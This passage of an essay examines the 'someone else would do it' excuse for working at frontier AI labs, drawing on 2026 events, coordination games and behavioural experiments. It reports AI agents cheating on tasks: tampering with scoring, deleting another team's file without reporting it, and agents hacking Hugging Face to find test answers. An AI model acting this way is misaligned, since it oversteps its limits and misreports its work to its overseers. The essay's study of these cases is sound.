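The third premise is a prediction about oneself, and most people who make it would benefit if it were true, because the job is interesting and pays well. Researchers at AI companies often own shares, and when Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to sell stock to the public at a valuation that, Nolan reported, could approach $2 trillion. Carlsmith recognised the problem and planned to arrange his finances so he could comfortably leave. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he would accept shares at all, since his job might one day require him to conclude that a model was unsafe to release. It is a good question, because refusing the shares would remove one reason to doubt his judgement.

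People can also be biased when they judge their own impact. In a reply to MacAskill, the Oxford Uehiro Centre observed that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do with their money, while the harm feels less personal because they share responsibility for it with everyone else in their industry. A researcher may likewise credit herself with every safety test she improved but attribute the faster arrival of the next model to the industry.

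MacAskill worried that idealists in lucrative jobs might gradually adopt the values of their colleagues. At a company full of idealists, the belief that the company is better than its rivals can have a similar effect. Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic for nearly two years and led a research infrastructure team, describes this process there in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Anyone who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and then finds it easier to justify compromises on safety. According to Zarkesh, the company was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing ahead as desirable.

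The change doesn't prove that anyone became less sincere. Carlsmith thought Anthropic's early reluctance to push the frontier was genuine, and noted that it had made sacrifices to avoid doing so. But The Next Web reported that in February 2026 the company also dropped a unilateral commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models. There may have been good reasons for each decision, but someone who joined because of the earlier policies now works under different ones, and the original comparison with a less careful replacement may no longer hold.

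In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind is too damaging. He thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has not had an accident as severe as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### How much companies' models differ

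Measurements published in December 2026 suggest that some developers produce safer models than others, so it may matter which of them builds advanced AI. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. As Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, each model goes through 25 scenarios, and it cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

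The table combines figures from Gray Swan with others that appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Company | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
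| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These differences support Amodei's view that developers' choices matter. The differences also matter for safety, since an Anthropic study from August 2026, cited by InternetUA, found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. If the realistic alternative to a model that cheats in 4 per cent of runs is one that cheats in 51 per cent, the second premise looks strong.

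But a company's name is a poor guide to how its models perform. Google's rates range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. Some of this difference may be general progress, since Google's worst model here belongs to an older generation, and some may reflect how individual teams trained their models. Someone choosing a job may therefore learn more from the record of the team she would join than from the company's reputation.

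The ranking also fits badly with Coxon's description of the two companies. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes better, yet OpenAI's models cheated less. Worrying about extinction may not make a developer better at preventing this kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI may also have had a particular incentive to improve, because its agents had hacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test.

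A cheating rate covers only a small part of what "careful" means. The rate also depends on the choice of tasks and on how well the testers detect cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to find cheating in its own evaluations, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Gray Swan's test also doesn't measure how a company affects the pace of the race, and the lab with the model that cheats least could still pressure its rivals into releasing theirs too early.

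### Evidence for the claim in a particular case

Suppose Maya has another offer, this time from a frontier lab, and wants to know whether the argument applies to her. She can start by asking the lab what it would do if it couldn't hire her, as 80,000 Hours advises. If it would offer the post to a second candidate next week, the first premise is probably true. If similar posts have been empty for months, the premise is probably false. She should also find out what the second candidate would do if she took the post, since a candidate who joined a rival lab would still be working in the field.

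To support the second premise, she needs to compare herself with the second candidate, or with people who have recently held such posts, rather than with the most reckless engineer she can imagine. If she is defending the lab as a whole, she needs several kinds of outside measurements, taken over several releases, that compare it with the companies likely to inherit its customers. The most helpful evidence would be safety practices that its rivals would not have adopted without it. Christiano's critic applied the same test of independence to RLHF.

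The third premise depends on what the job allows Maya to decide. A manager who can delay a release has more chances to be careful than an engineer who makes training faster. Maya can ask for examples of people in that job who stopped or changed something even though it significantly hurt the company. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Dates, sums of money and independent confirmation would make such cases much stronger evidence. Carlsmith is right to be wary of plans that rely on a company making such sacrifices when they would cripple it.

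The fourth premise depends less on measurement. MacAskill's question about Sophie helps here. Would the people at risk ask Maya to take the job if they knew all the facts? They might if her job were to run the safety tests, but might not if it were to make the next model more powerful. She would also be taking part in whatever wrong the lab does, even while trying to improve the lab, so a small expected benefit may not be enough.

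Finally, Maya should check that the argument is her real reason for taking the job, as Gardner required of his arms dealer. She can ask whether she would turn the job down if the second candidate were equally careful. If she would still accept, she wants the job for some other reason and should judge it by that reason. If she would decline, she can follow MacAskill's suggestion that idealists guard against corruption by declaring their intentions publicly. Before she starts, she could publish what she expects to change within two years and what would make her resign, and ask someone outside the company to check whether she has kept to it.

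## Whether advanced AI is inevitable if researchers act together

Maya can decide only about her own job. If she turns it down, a second candidate may take it, and if he turns it down too, there may be a third. Each of them can truthfully say that the lab will build its model anyway, but it doesn't follow that the model would be built if they all turned the job down.

As with the skippers in the fishing fleet, the replacement claim can be true of every researcher while the inevitability claim is false. Suppose building a certain model takes 1,000 skilled people, and 5,000 are able and willing to do it. Any one of the 5,000 could quit without preventing the model from being built. But if 4,001 refused, leaving 999, the project would stall unless somebody could train enough willing replacements.

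Whether advanced AI is inevitable depends largely on who agrees to stop. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei wrote that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor. He argued that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Both are claims that others would continue the work, so neither covers the case in which the authoritarian countries stop too.

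Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complains that people who worry about what happens if "we" slow down seldom explain who "we" are. She points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in a great position to propose that both countries slow down.

### The best arguments for inevitability

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development does not "effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding decisions affect which capabilities come first, but general progress in instruments and understanding makes the neglected ones easier to obtain, until "even a tiny effort" is enough.

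A made-up example shows how this might work for AI. Suppose that training a dangerous model costs $1 billion today. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, the same model will cost about $130,000 in five years, and a small group of enthusiasts could afford it. Now suppose instead that all AI researchers stop and methods no longer improve, but chips still get 30 per cent cheaper every year. The cost then takes about 25 years to fall that far. The model is "inevitable" in both cases, but in the second the world has about 20 more years to prepare.

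Bostrom's condition concerns science and technology as a whole, so the conjecture would still apply if only AI researchers stopped their work. But he also describes how it could be false. Some technology might be too difficult however long people tried, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though other research continued. Lasting restraint on AI would be an example of the second case, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that such restraint must fail is assuming what they need to show.

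Even if the conjecture is true, it does not determine when a technology will arrive. Bostrom grants that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at a different time or not at all. He adds that people who obtain a capability need not use it, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. In the earlier example of the deadly virus and the detection network, a million lives depended on that order.

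In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism that could work much faster. He argued that economic and military competition can force societies along a fixed technological path. A ruler may be free to reject a new weapon, but a neighbour who adopts it can conquer him, so the rulers who remain are those who adopted it. Similarly, companies that reject a cheaper way of making things lose their customers to competitors that adopt it. Civilisations may therefore all end up with the same machines over centuries, even though the people in any single laboratory make choices throughout their work.

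If Dafoe is right, restraint should last longest where competition is weak. Tokugawa Japan fits this pattern, since it was mostly at peace and largely closed to foreigners. It restricted firearms for about 250 years.

The mechanism also requires the technology to help whoever has it. An army with rifles beats an army without them, but a company gains nothing lasting from an AI that escapes its control and wrecks the economy. Competition would discourage people from building such a system if they could see the danger clearly, but it will encourage them if they think the danger is slight or if most of the harm would fall on others.

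### Technologies that people have held back

Grace thinks economic forces are weaker than people suppose. She says worries about safety or ethics have greatly slowed the development or use of valuable technologies, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Countries have mostly avoided cloning people, even without an explicit agreement not to. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies.

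Progress can also be slow when nobody is trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but according to Grace, nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were then killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives a longer list in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). It includes atomic aircraft, weather weapons, a Soviet internet, and a plan for bombs about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas also lists AI, suggesting that neural networks may have arrived decades late because early attention, money and hardware favoured a rival approach based on symbols. He argues that such lists are too short because people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and forget the ones nobody built.

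The list is weaker evidence than its length suggests, though. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them, so their case is little evidence of whether people can deliberately give up something they want. Other projects were dropped because they cost too much or seemed unlikely to work. Maas thinks worries about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure were the real reason in only a few cases.

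Biologists provided one of the clearest cases of researchers acting together. In 1974 a group of leading scientists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the new microbes might spread disease. Researchers respected the moratorium. In 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules that allowed most of the work to resume but kept the most dangerous experiments off limits.

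Like AI researchers, these biologists saw the danger in their own work before an accident happened, and they were competing to publish first. But fewer laboratories were involved, and many depended on government grants, so funding agencies could make following the rules a condition of funding. Hardly anyone was yet making a fortune from the technique. By contrast, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market was tied to hopes about AI. Asilomar is a good precedent for a short, conditional delay, but not for giving up a technology permanently.

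The stakes of nuclear weapons are closer to those of AI. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, and most of them ended without a bomb. So governments can give up a weapon of great strategic value, even when their rivals have it. But several countries did build the bomb, and nearly all of them have kept it. If a single badly controlled AI could cause a catastrophe, cutting the number of builders from thirty to nine would not be enough.

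Bomb-making also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can look for the plants that produce them. For AI, they might look for large data centres full of specialised chips. As methods improve, however, a given model needs fewer chips, so an agreement that controls only data centres would gradually stop working. Maas concludes that several features that helped restraint in the past are weak or missing for AI, including a long and uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion.

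Scientists have also tried to restrain publication. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilárd asked colleagues not to publish results that could help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and published, and others then saw little point in holding back. Szilárd and his colleagues had more success from 1940, after the war had led more scientists to share their fear and American journals agreed to withhold papers.

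### Two games that look alike

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. Grace uses simple numbers to show when that description is right. Two players each own goods worth 10 units, and each can build a weapon at a cost of 1. If only one builds, the builder takes everything the other has. Each cell gives your result first and then your rival's:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival stops | Rival builds |
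|---|---|---|
| **You stop** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **You build** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If your rival stops, you get 9 by building and 0 by stopping. If your rival builds, you lose 1 by building and 10 by stopping. So you do better by building either way, and so does your rival, although you would both be better off if neither of you built.

Now suppose that building has a 50 per cent chance of destroying everything both players own. If the world survives, the original rules apply.

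| Assurance game | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You stop** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **You build** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

If your rival builds, you still do better by building, because the result is −6 rather than −10. But if your rival stops, you do better by stopping too, because building alone now has an expected result of −1. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each player would stop if sure that the other would.

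With Grace's numbers, we can work out how dangerous the technology has to be for one game to turn into the other. Let p be the chance that building destroys everything. The advantage of building over stopping is then:

- If the rival stops: −1 − 10p + 10(1 − p) = 9 − 20p
- If the rival builds: (−1 − 10p) − (−10) = 9 − 10p

Below 45 per cent both are positive, and the players face a prisoner's dilemma. Between 45 and 90 per cent they face an assurance game. Above 90 per cent neither should build, whatever the other does.

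These thresholds are high because, in this game, losing everything in a catastrophe is no worse for a player than losing everything to a rival. Grace stresses that the numbers are invented. If the catastrophe is instead 100 times worse than defeat, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the risk passes about 0.9 per cent. People who put the risk above 10 per cent, as Evan Hubinger does, should therefore be very reluctant to say that a lab would gain by continuing even if all the others stopped.

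However, the players' choices depend on the risk they believe in. If one lab puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and another puts it at 0.01 per cent, the second will build whatever the first does, which gives the first a reason to build as well. Better evidence about the danger can change which game they are playing, even if no one becomes more generous.

The model also assumes that a second builder adds no risk once the first has started, which is the replacement claim in another form. If two labs in a hurry are more dangerous than one, joining the race is worse than the table implies. In a more detailed model, Grace lets each side divide its effort between safety and speed, and assumes that half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. In one of her examples, the best response to a reckless rival is to put all effort into safety and let the rival win. She doesn't trust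 this model much either, but it shows that a rival's decision to race doesn't justify racing without further argument.

### What pledges and inspections can do

In the assurance game, the remaining problem is trust. With the numbers in the second table, stopping is your best choice if you think there is more than an 80 per cent chance that your rival will stop too. A pledge to stop if the others do can raise your confidence that they will, and so can inspectors who check whether they have kept their word, even if everyone remains just as selfish. If inspections raise your confidence from 60 to 90 per cent, your best choice changes from continuing to stopping.

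Trust gets harder as the number of rivals grows. Suppose five other labs have pledged to stop, each is 95 per cent likely to keep its promise independently of the others, and a single cheat would spoil the agreement. The chance that all five comply is only 77 per cent, which is too low for a lab to trust the agreement.

In the prisoner's dilemma, being certain that your rival has stopped doesn't give you a reason to stop, because you still gain 9 units by breaking your promise. Someone has to change the payoffs, for example by imposing a penalty of more than 9 units on anyone who builds, or by making future trade depend on good behaviour. Inspections are still necessary, since nobody can punish cheating they haven't noticed, but they have to come with enforcement. A government could enforce an agreement between companies, but great powers would have to rely on threats against each other,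 such as resuming their own programmes.

### What happened in 2026

The year began badly for joint restraint. In February, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. The same month, the Pentagon was pressing the company to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance and for weapons that kill without human oversight. Anthropic refused, but its refusal would achieve little if a competitor accepted.

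Employees of Google and OpenAI therefore signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their own leaders to refuse too. They wrote that such pressure works only if none of them know where the others stand. This treats the problem as an assurance game. The employees had shown where they stood, but they couldn't commit their employers. Within days OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, though it said the agreement contained similar limits.

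By the summer, the companies themselves were asking for coordination. On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

A week later, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. There were 1,324 by 2 August, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), and nearly 1,400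 by mid-September.

The signatories acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure" and asked for the means to slow down together, but they did not promise to stop anything. A copy of the first day's list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), contains 267 anonymous signatures, nearly a quarter of the total. Some of those who signed anonymously may have feared for their careers. Colleagues can still see from an anonymous signature that somebody agrees, but it gives them less assurance than a name because nobody can hold the signatory to it.

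In September Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically, and a more capable swarm of agents like OpenAI's could have done catastrophic damage. He thought that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

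1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

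In January, Amodei thought it untenable to slow AI substantially, but by September he was asking for that. He had not decided that AI was avoidable, and in November he still opposed a halt, partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. When someone who runs a frontier lab predicts that nobody will slow down, he is partly predicting his own behavior, so he can help make the prediction false.

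In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, wrote that the companies first had to agree on what "paced" development means, such as whether to limit what models can do or how much compute goes into new ones. Then they needed a way to check compliance and a government willing to remove legal obstacles and bind any company that refused. Leicht warned that the world would face almost as much risk if even one major developer defected. Singer added that the science of verification was still at a very early stage.

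President Trump rejected a slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving. The suspicion of self-interest has some basis, since a limit on progress could protect the companies already in the lead. But it can't explain why hundreds of employees who don't set company strategy signed.

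Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most familiar reply, that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge.

Beijing seemed to prove them right when its foreign ministry called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering". Qi (2026) reported in the state-run *Global Times* article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Chinese experts thought Amodei and his American opponents shared the aim of containing China. The experts had some grounds for this, since Amodei wanted to preserve the American lead and keep restricting chip exports.

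China's refusal is good evidence that it would not have paused in September 2026 at an American company's request, but much weaker evidence about what it would do if the United States offered to slow down too. The United States made no such offer, and could hardly have made one while its president rejected the idea. Singer thought that Beijing's position might change once Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models, which would raise their estimate of p in the two games.

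Relations between the US and Chinese governments changed a little over the autumn. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents, though he kept chip controls out of the talks and Beijing gave no immediate answer. In early October he criticised AI "alarmism" but conceded that more cooperation with China was desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). By November the two governments had set up a dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes it as coming "without a commitment to slow AI development".

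By December, AI development had slowed very little. OpenAI had interrupted its training after an accident. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei had outlined a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. No binding agreement between companies or countries limited the pace of development. This is discouraging evidence about whether researchers and governments will cooperate soon. But it doesn't support the claim that advanced AI is inevitable even if everyone acts together, because nobody had tried that.

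The year's events also suggest that the people involved had different motives and beliefs. Many employees apparently wanted to slow down if others would, and so did some of their chief executives. Investors and politicians may have cared more about winning, or believed less in the danger. If so, assurance that the others would slow down could be enough for the labs, but an agreement that includes governments would also need penalties, or evidence that changes their minds.

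### When a crowd has a duty to organise

The employees who signed these letters work for rival companies, and no organisation can decide for all of them. The philosopher Virginia Held argued in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) that we should sometimes blame such a scattered group for failing to act.

In one of Held's examples, a few strangers share a subway car, and one of them strangles another. The others could easily overpower him together, but they sit and watch. Held thinks that although they were never a group, they are morally responsible for not stopping him, because any reasonable person could see what they had to do.

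In another example, three passers-by find a man trapped under a collapsed building. He is bleeding and they could free him, but he dies while they argue about how to move the rubble. It isn't obvious which method was right, so we can't blame them for not using a particular one. Held argues that we can blame them for not forming a group that could choose a method.

AI researchers are more like the passers-by. Those who fear a catastrophe disagree about whether to seek a treaty, slow down, resign like Jacob Coxon or build carefully. On Held's view they still have to act, but they must first create some way of reaching a decision. Their task is also harder than that of three people on a street, because they work in different countries and antitrust law may limit what competing companies can agree to. They can only have a duty to do what is possible, but they could write a letter, form a professional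 association or hold a vote among colleagues.

Held's argument applies especially to researchers who use the excuse. Someone who says "I would stop, but others would do it" is saying that the others are her only obstacle to stopping. She could sign a conditional pledge, for example to stop working on AI that improves itself once 80 per cent of the people doing such work have made the same promise and outside evaluators can check that they are keeping it. She gives up nothing unless enough people join, and at that point the others are no longer ready to replace her, so she no longer has her reason to continue.

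She may still have good reasons not to sign. She might think that the work does more good than harm, that the evaluators would fail to catch a cheat, or that signing could put her visa at risk. But these are different defences, and she would have to argue for them separately.

Signing doesn't make up for a researcher's own contribution either. Suppose that 1,400 signatures together raise the chance of a one-year delay by one percentage point. The expected delay is then about 88 hours, or just under four minutes per signature. If a researcher's career brings AI forward by an hour, her signature would offset about a sixteenth of that.

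## What experiments show about people who use the excuse

A conditional pledge works only if researchers become more willing to stop once nobody else would take their place. Economists have tested the same idea by paying people to do something harmful and varying whether somebody else is likely to do it anyway. People mostly behave worse when they think they are replaceable, but the results conflict on whether a shared sense that the act is wrong can prevent this.

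### Eight people and eight mice

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each to agree to the killing of healthy young mice. Everyone first watched a video in which gas slowly killed four mice. 124 participants decided alone about one mouse each. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each member who agreed got €10, but all eight mice died if even one member agreed. Members chose at the same time, without knowing what the others would do.

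Of the people who decided alone, 46.0 per cent took the money, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups. Every group lost all its mice. Most of the extra deaths came from the rule rather than the change in behaviour, because a group whose members behaved exactly like people deciding alone would still have spared its mice less than 1 per cent of the time.

The change in behaviour may still be larger than the difference between those two percentages, because group members risked eight deaths instead of one. Falk and colleagues estimated that only about 9 per cent of them would have killed eight mice for €10 if each had decided alone. But that estimate comes from a statistical model, not from people who faced the choice.

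A group member who refused could save the mice only if the other seven refused too. Given how many people refused, the chance of that was about 1 in 480. When Falk and colleagues asked group members to estimate it, a quarter put it above 35 per cent. So the replacement claim was much closer to the truth than many participants realised. Participants who thought their own refusal was unlikely to matter were more likely to take the money.

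It isn't obvious that these people behaved badly. If the chance that one person's choice would make a difference was 1 in 480, giving up €10 saved a sixtieth of a mouse on average, and an animal lover could have done more good by taking the money and donating it. But this defence only works for people who believed the chance was that low. A participant who put it at 35 per cent and still took the money was sacrificing nearly three mice in expectation, more than anyone who decided alone. Falk and colleagues estimated that about 14 per cent of participants would refuse the money whatever the odds.

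The mice came from laboratories that had bred them for research, had no use for them and would normally have gassed them. Participants learned this only afterwards. So even those who decided alone killed mice that would have died without the experiment, but this can't excuse them, because it played no part in their decision.

In a second experiment, people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. Again, they were more selfish in groups. When Falk and colleagues repeated the choice, people in groups became even more selfish, while people who decided alone gave about as often as before. In another version, group members chose one after another. Once they learned that somebody had already taken the money, hardly anyone who chose later picked the charity. A researcher who hears that a rival has already released a dangerous method is in a similar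 position.

### Whether a social norm limits the excuse

In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023), Bartling and Özdemir tested experimentally whether people justify selfish acts by saying that someone else would do them otherwise. In a 2017 version of the paper, they reported that people did not use this excuse if the act was immoral under a social norm, meaning a shared view of which acts are appropriate. Without such a norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly when someone else could otherwise have done so. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir say only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

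Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, found almost the opposite. They set up markets in Amsterdam, each with five buyers and five sellers. Every trade gave the buyer and seller money to split, from €3.80 for the earliest trades down to 20 cents for the last. It also cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine.

The markets differed in how much each person could trade. If everyone has a fixed allowance, a person who refuses to use hers lowers the number of trades the market can reach. If there is no allowance, anybody else can make the trade she turned down. A hundred people took part in each kind of market, and Ziegler and colleagues compared the volume of trade with what completely selfish traders would have reached:

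| Limit on each person | Trade as a share of the fully selfish level | People who tried to make the 20-cent trades |
|---|---|---|
| One trade | 75.5% | 16% |
| Three trades | 78.3% | 32% |
| None (up to all 15 trades) | 99% | 83% |

Raising the limit from one trade to three made little difference to the total. Removing the limit led people to behave as if the vaccines didn't matter at all, although they knew that this was wrong. After trading, participants predicted how others in their session would rate a trade that earned someone €1 and cancelled a €1.50 donation. On average, they expected others to rate it "somewhat socially inappropriate" at best, and their answers hardly differed between the three kinds of market.

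A few greedy traders could have produced the same total by making every trade themselves, without anyone else using the excuse. To test this, Ziegler and colleagues formed markets entirely from people with middling concern for the donations, and these markets traded about as much as the others. In the original markets without a limit, 72 per cent of the people who cared more than the median trader about the donations still tried to make at least one of the 20-cent trades.

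They also changed what people believed by showing some participants figures from an earlier session in which many people had kept trading, and others figures from a session in which few had. Those who saw the higher figures traded more. This is better evidence that the belief causes the behaviour than the mouse experiment, because Falk and colleagues asked about beliefs only after people had chosen, and someone who has just agreed to kill a mouse may want to think that the others did too. However, bystanders with nothing to justify gave similar estimates in both research projects, so self-deception probably doesn't explain much of the result.

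### Why the results conflict

One possible explanation is that norms vary in strength. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, asked 62 people how most others would rate somebody who took 20 Swiss francs and so cancelled a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's operation. All but one expected the others to call it inappropriate, and about half expected "very inappropriate". The norm against cancelling a few doses of vaccine was milder. People may follow a strong norm even when the excuse is available, but not a mild one. Testing this would require experiments that change only the strength of the norm.

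The setting may matter too. Abellan notes in *If I don't buy it, someone else will* that most earlier tests, including Bartling and Özdemir's, took place outside markets. People in the Amsterdam markets knew what others thought they *should* do, but they also watched one trade after another go through, and the trades seem to have influenced them more.

Repetition could also weaken people's restraint. In a 2013 experiment by Falk and Szech, 45.9 per cent of people would kill a mouse for €10 when deciding alone, but 75.9 per cent would in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir pointed out that people had decided once when alone but ten times in the market. In their own experiment with the leprosy donations, they varied the setting and the number of rounds separately, and concluded that repetition, not the market, caused the change. Repetition can't explain the Amsterdam results by itself, since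 people traded for four rounds in every kind of market. But the excuse may spread over repeated rounds, as it did when Falk and colleagues repeated the charity experiment.

Newer evidence suggests that the excuse can change the norm itself. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) surveyed 2,414 people representative of the German population. In three cases, each person chose between a cheaper product and a cleaner one, such as an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train journey that took as long. One group read that the flight and the train would run anyway and still had seats, and that other people faced the same choice. Another group read the same facts plus a sentence saying that someone else might take the flight if they didn't.

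In the preliminary results, that extra sentence led more people to choose the dirtier product, especially for travel and clothing. It also made people think selfish choices were more common, changed how socially acceptable they found those choices, and made them willing to give up the cleaner product for a smaller discount. So people who hear the excuse often enough may come to see the act as normal, and a norm that protected them at first may weaken. The excuse that the seat would go to waste if they didn't take it worked even better. The two excuses contradict each other about whether someone else would take the seat, which suggests that people don't need a very good reason.

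Danzer and Holzmann carried out one choice for a fifth of the participants. Those who had chosen the flight received the €25 difference in price. For those who had chosen the train, the experimenters paid a charity to prevent 156 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions. Nobody else could make that decision in a participant's place, so the excuse was false for the real money, even though it was plausible for the imaginary flight. It still seems to have affected what people did with the money.

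Using the excuse can also give people a false impression of each other. In the Amsterdam experiment, participants in the markets with larger limits or none underestimated how much their fellow traders cared about the donations. They had seen others trade and apparently took this for indifference, though many of the others were probably also thinking "someone else will do it." Rival AI companies could make the same mistake about each other. Public letters can correct it by showing that a competitor's employees are also worried, but the Amsterdam traders already agreed that trading was wrong and still lacked a reason to expect others to stop.

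### How people judge someone who was replaceable

People may accept an excuse from themselves that they would reject from others. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, studied how replaceability affects judgements of other people. In their counterfactual replacement model, an observer imagines that the person had not been available and works out how likely it is that somebody else would have stepped in:

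replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here n is the number of possible replacements, and each p is the chance that one of them would have said yes. If each p is 75 per cent, one replacement gives a replaceability of 0.75, two give 0.94 and three give 0.98. The more replaceable someone was, the less responsible the observer should hold them, and the first replacement should reduce that responsibility much more than the third.

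Wu and Gerstenberg tested this in three experiments with 100 people each. Half the participants read about a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor had built a ship together. All three were necessary, and participants rated how responsible each was for the ship from 0 to 100. The other half judged the gears in a machine that had spare gears.

The first experiment varied the number of spare craftspeople or gears from none to three. Ratings fell as the number rose, and fell most between none and one, as the model predicts. The second experiment also varied how busy the spare craftspeople were. Someone with four replacements who were probably free got an average rating of 63.3, while someone with four busy ones got 69.5, so participants considered the replacements' availability as well as their number.

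In the third experiment, Wu and Gerstenberg varied how likely the person who helped had been to say yes. Participants rated helpers as slightly more responsible when they had been more likely to help, although the difference was clear only for gears. A rival theory predicts the opposite, that people hold someone less responsible if it is hard to imagine them acting differently. The result resembles Frankfurt's view that Jones remains responsible even though he could not have avoided the act.

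*Corrigendum to 'If not me, then who?'* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2025) corrects the original statement that participants were randomly assigned to judge either craftspeople or gears. In each experiment, the first 50 people judged craftspeople and the next 50 judged gears. This weakens any comparison between the two groups, but not the main result, because every participant rated contributors with different numbers of replacements.

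The results give the excuse only limited support. In the second experiment, the model fitted best with a 75 per cent chance that a craftsperson who was probably free would say yes. With four such replacements, the chance that at least one would say yes was 99.6 per cent. If people were responsible only for what their acts change, someone with four such replacements should have received a responsibility rating close to zero, but participants gave 63 out of 100. Depending on the experiment, between 10 and 18 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople gave answers that fitted best with ignoring replacements altogether.

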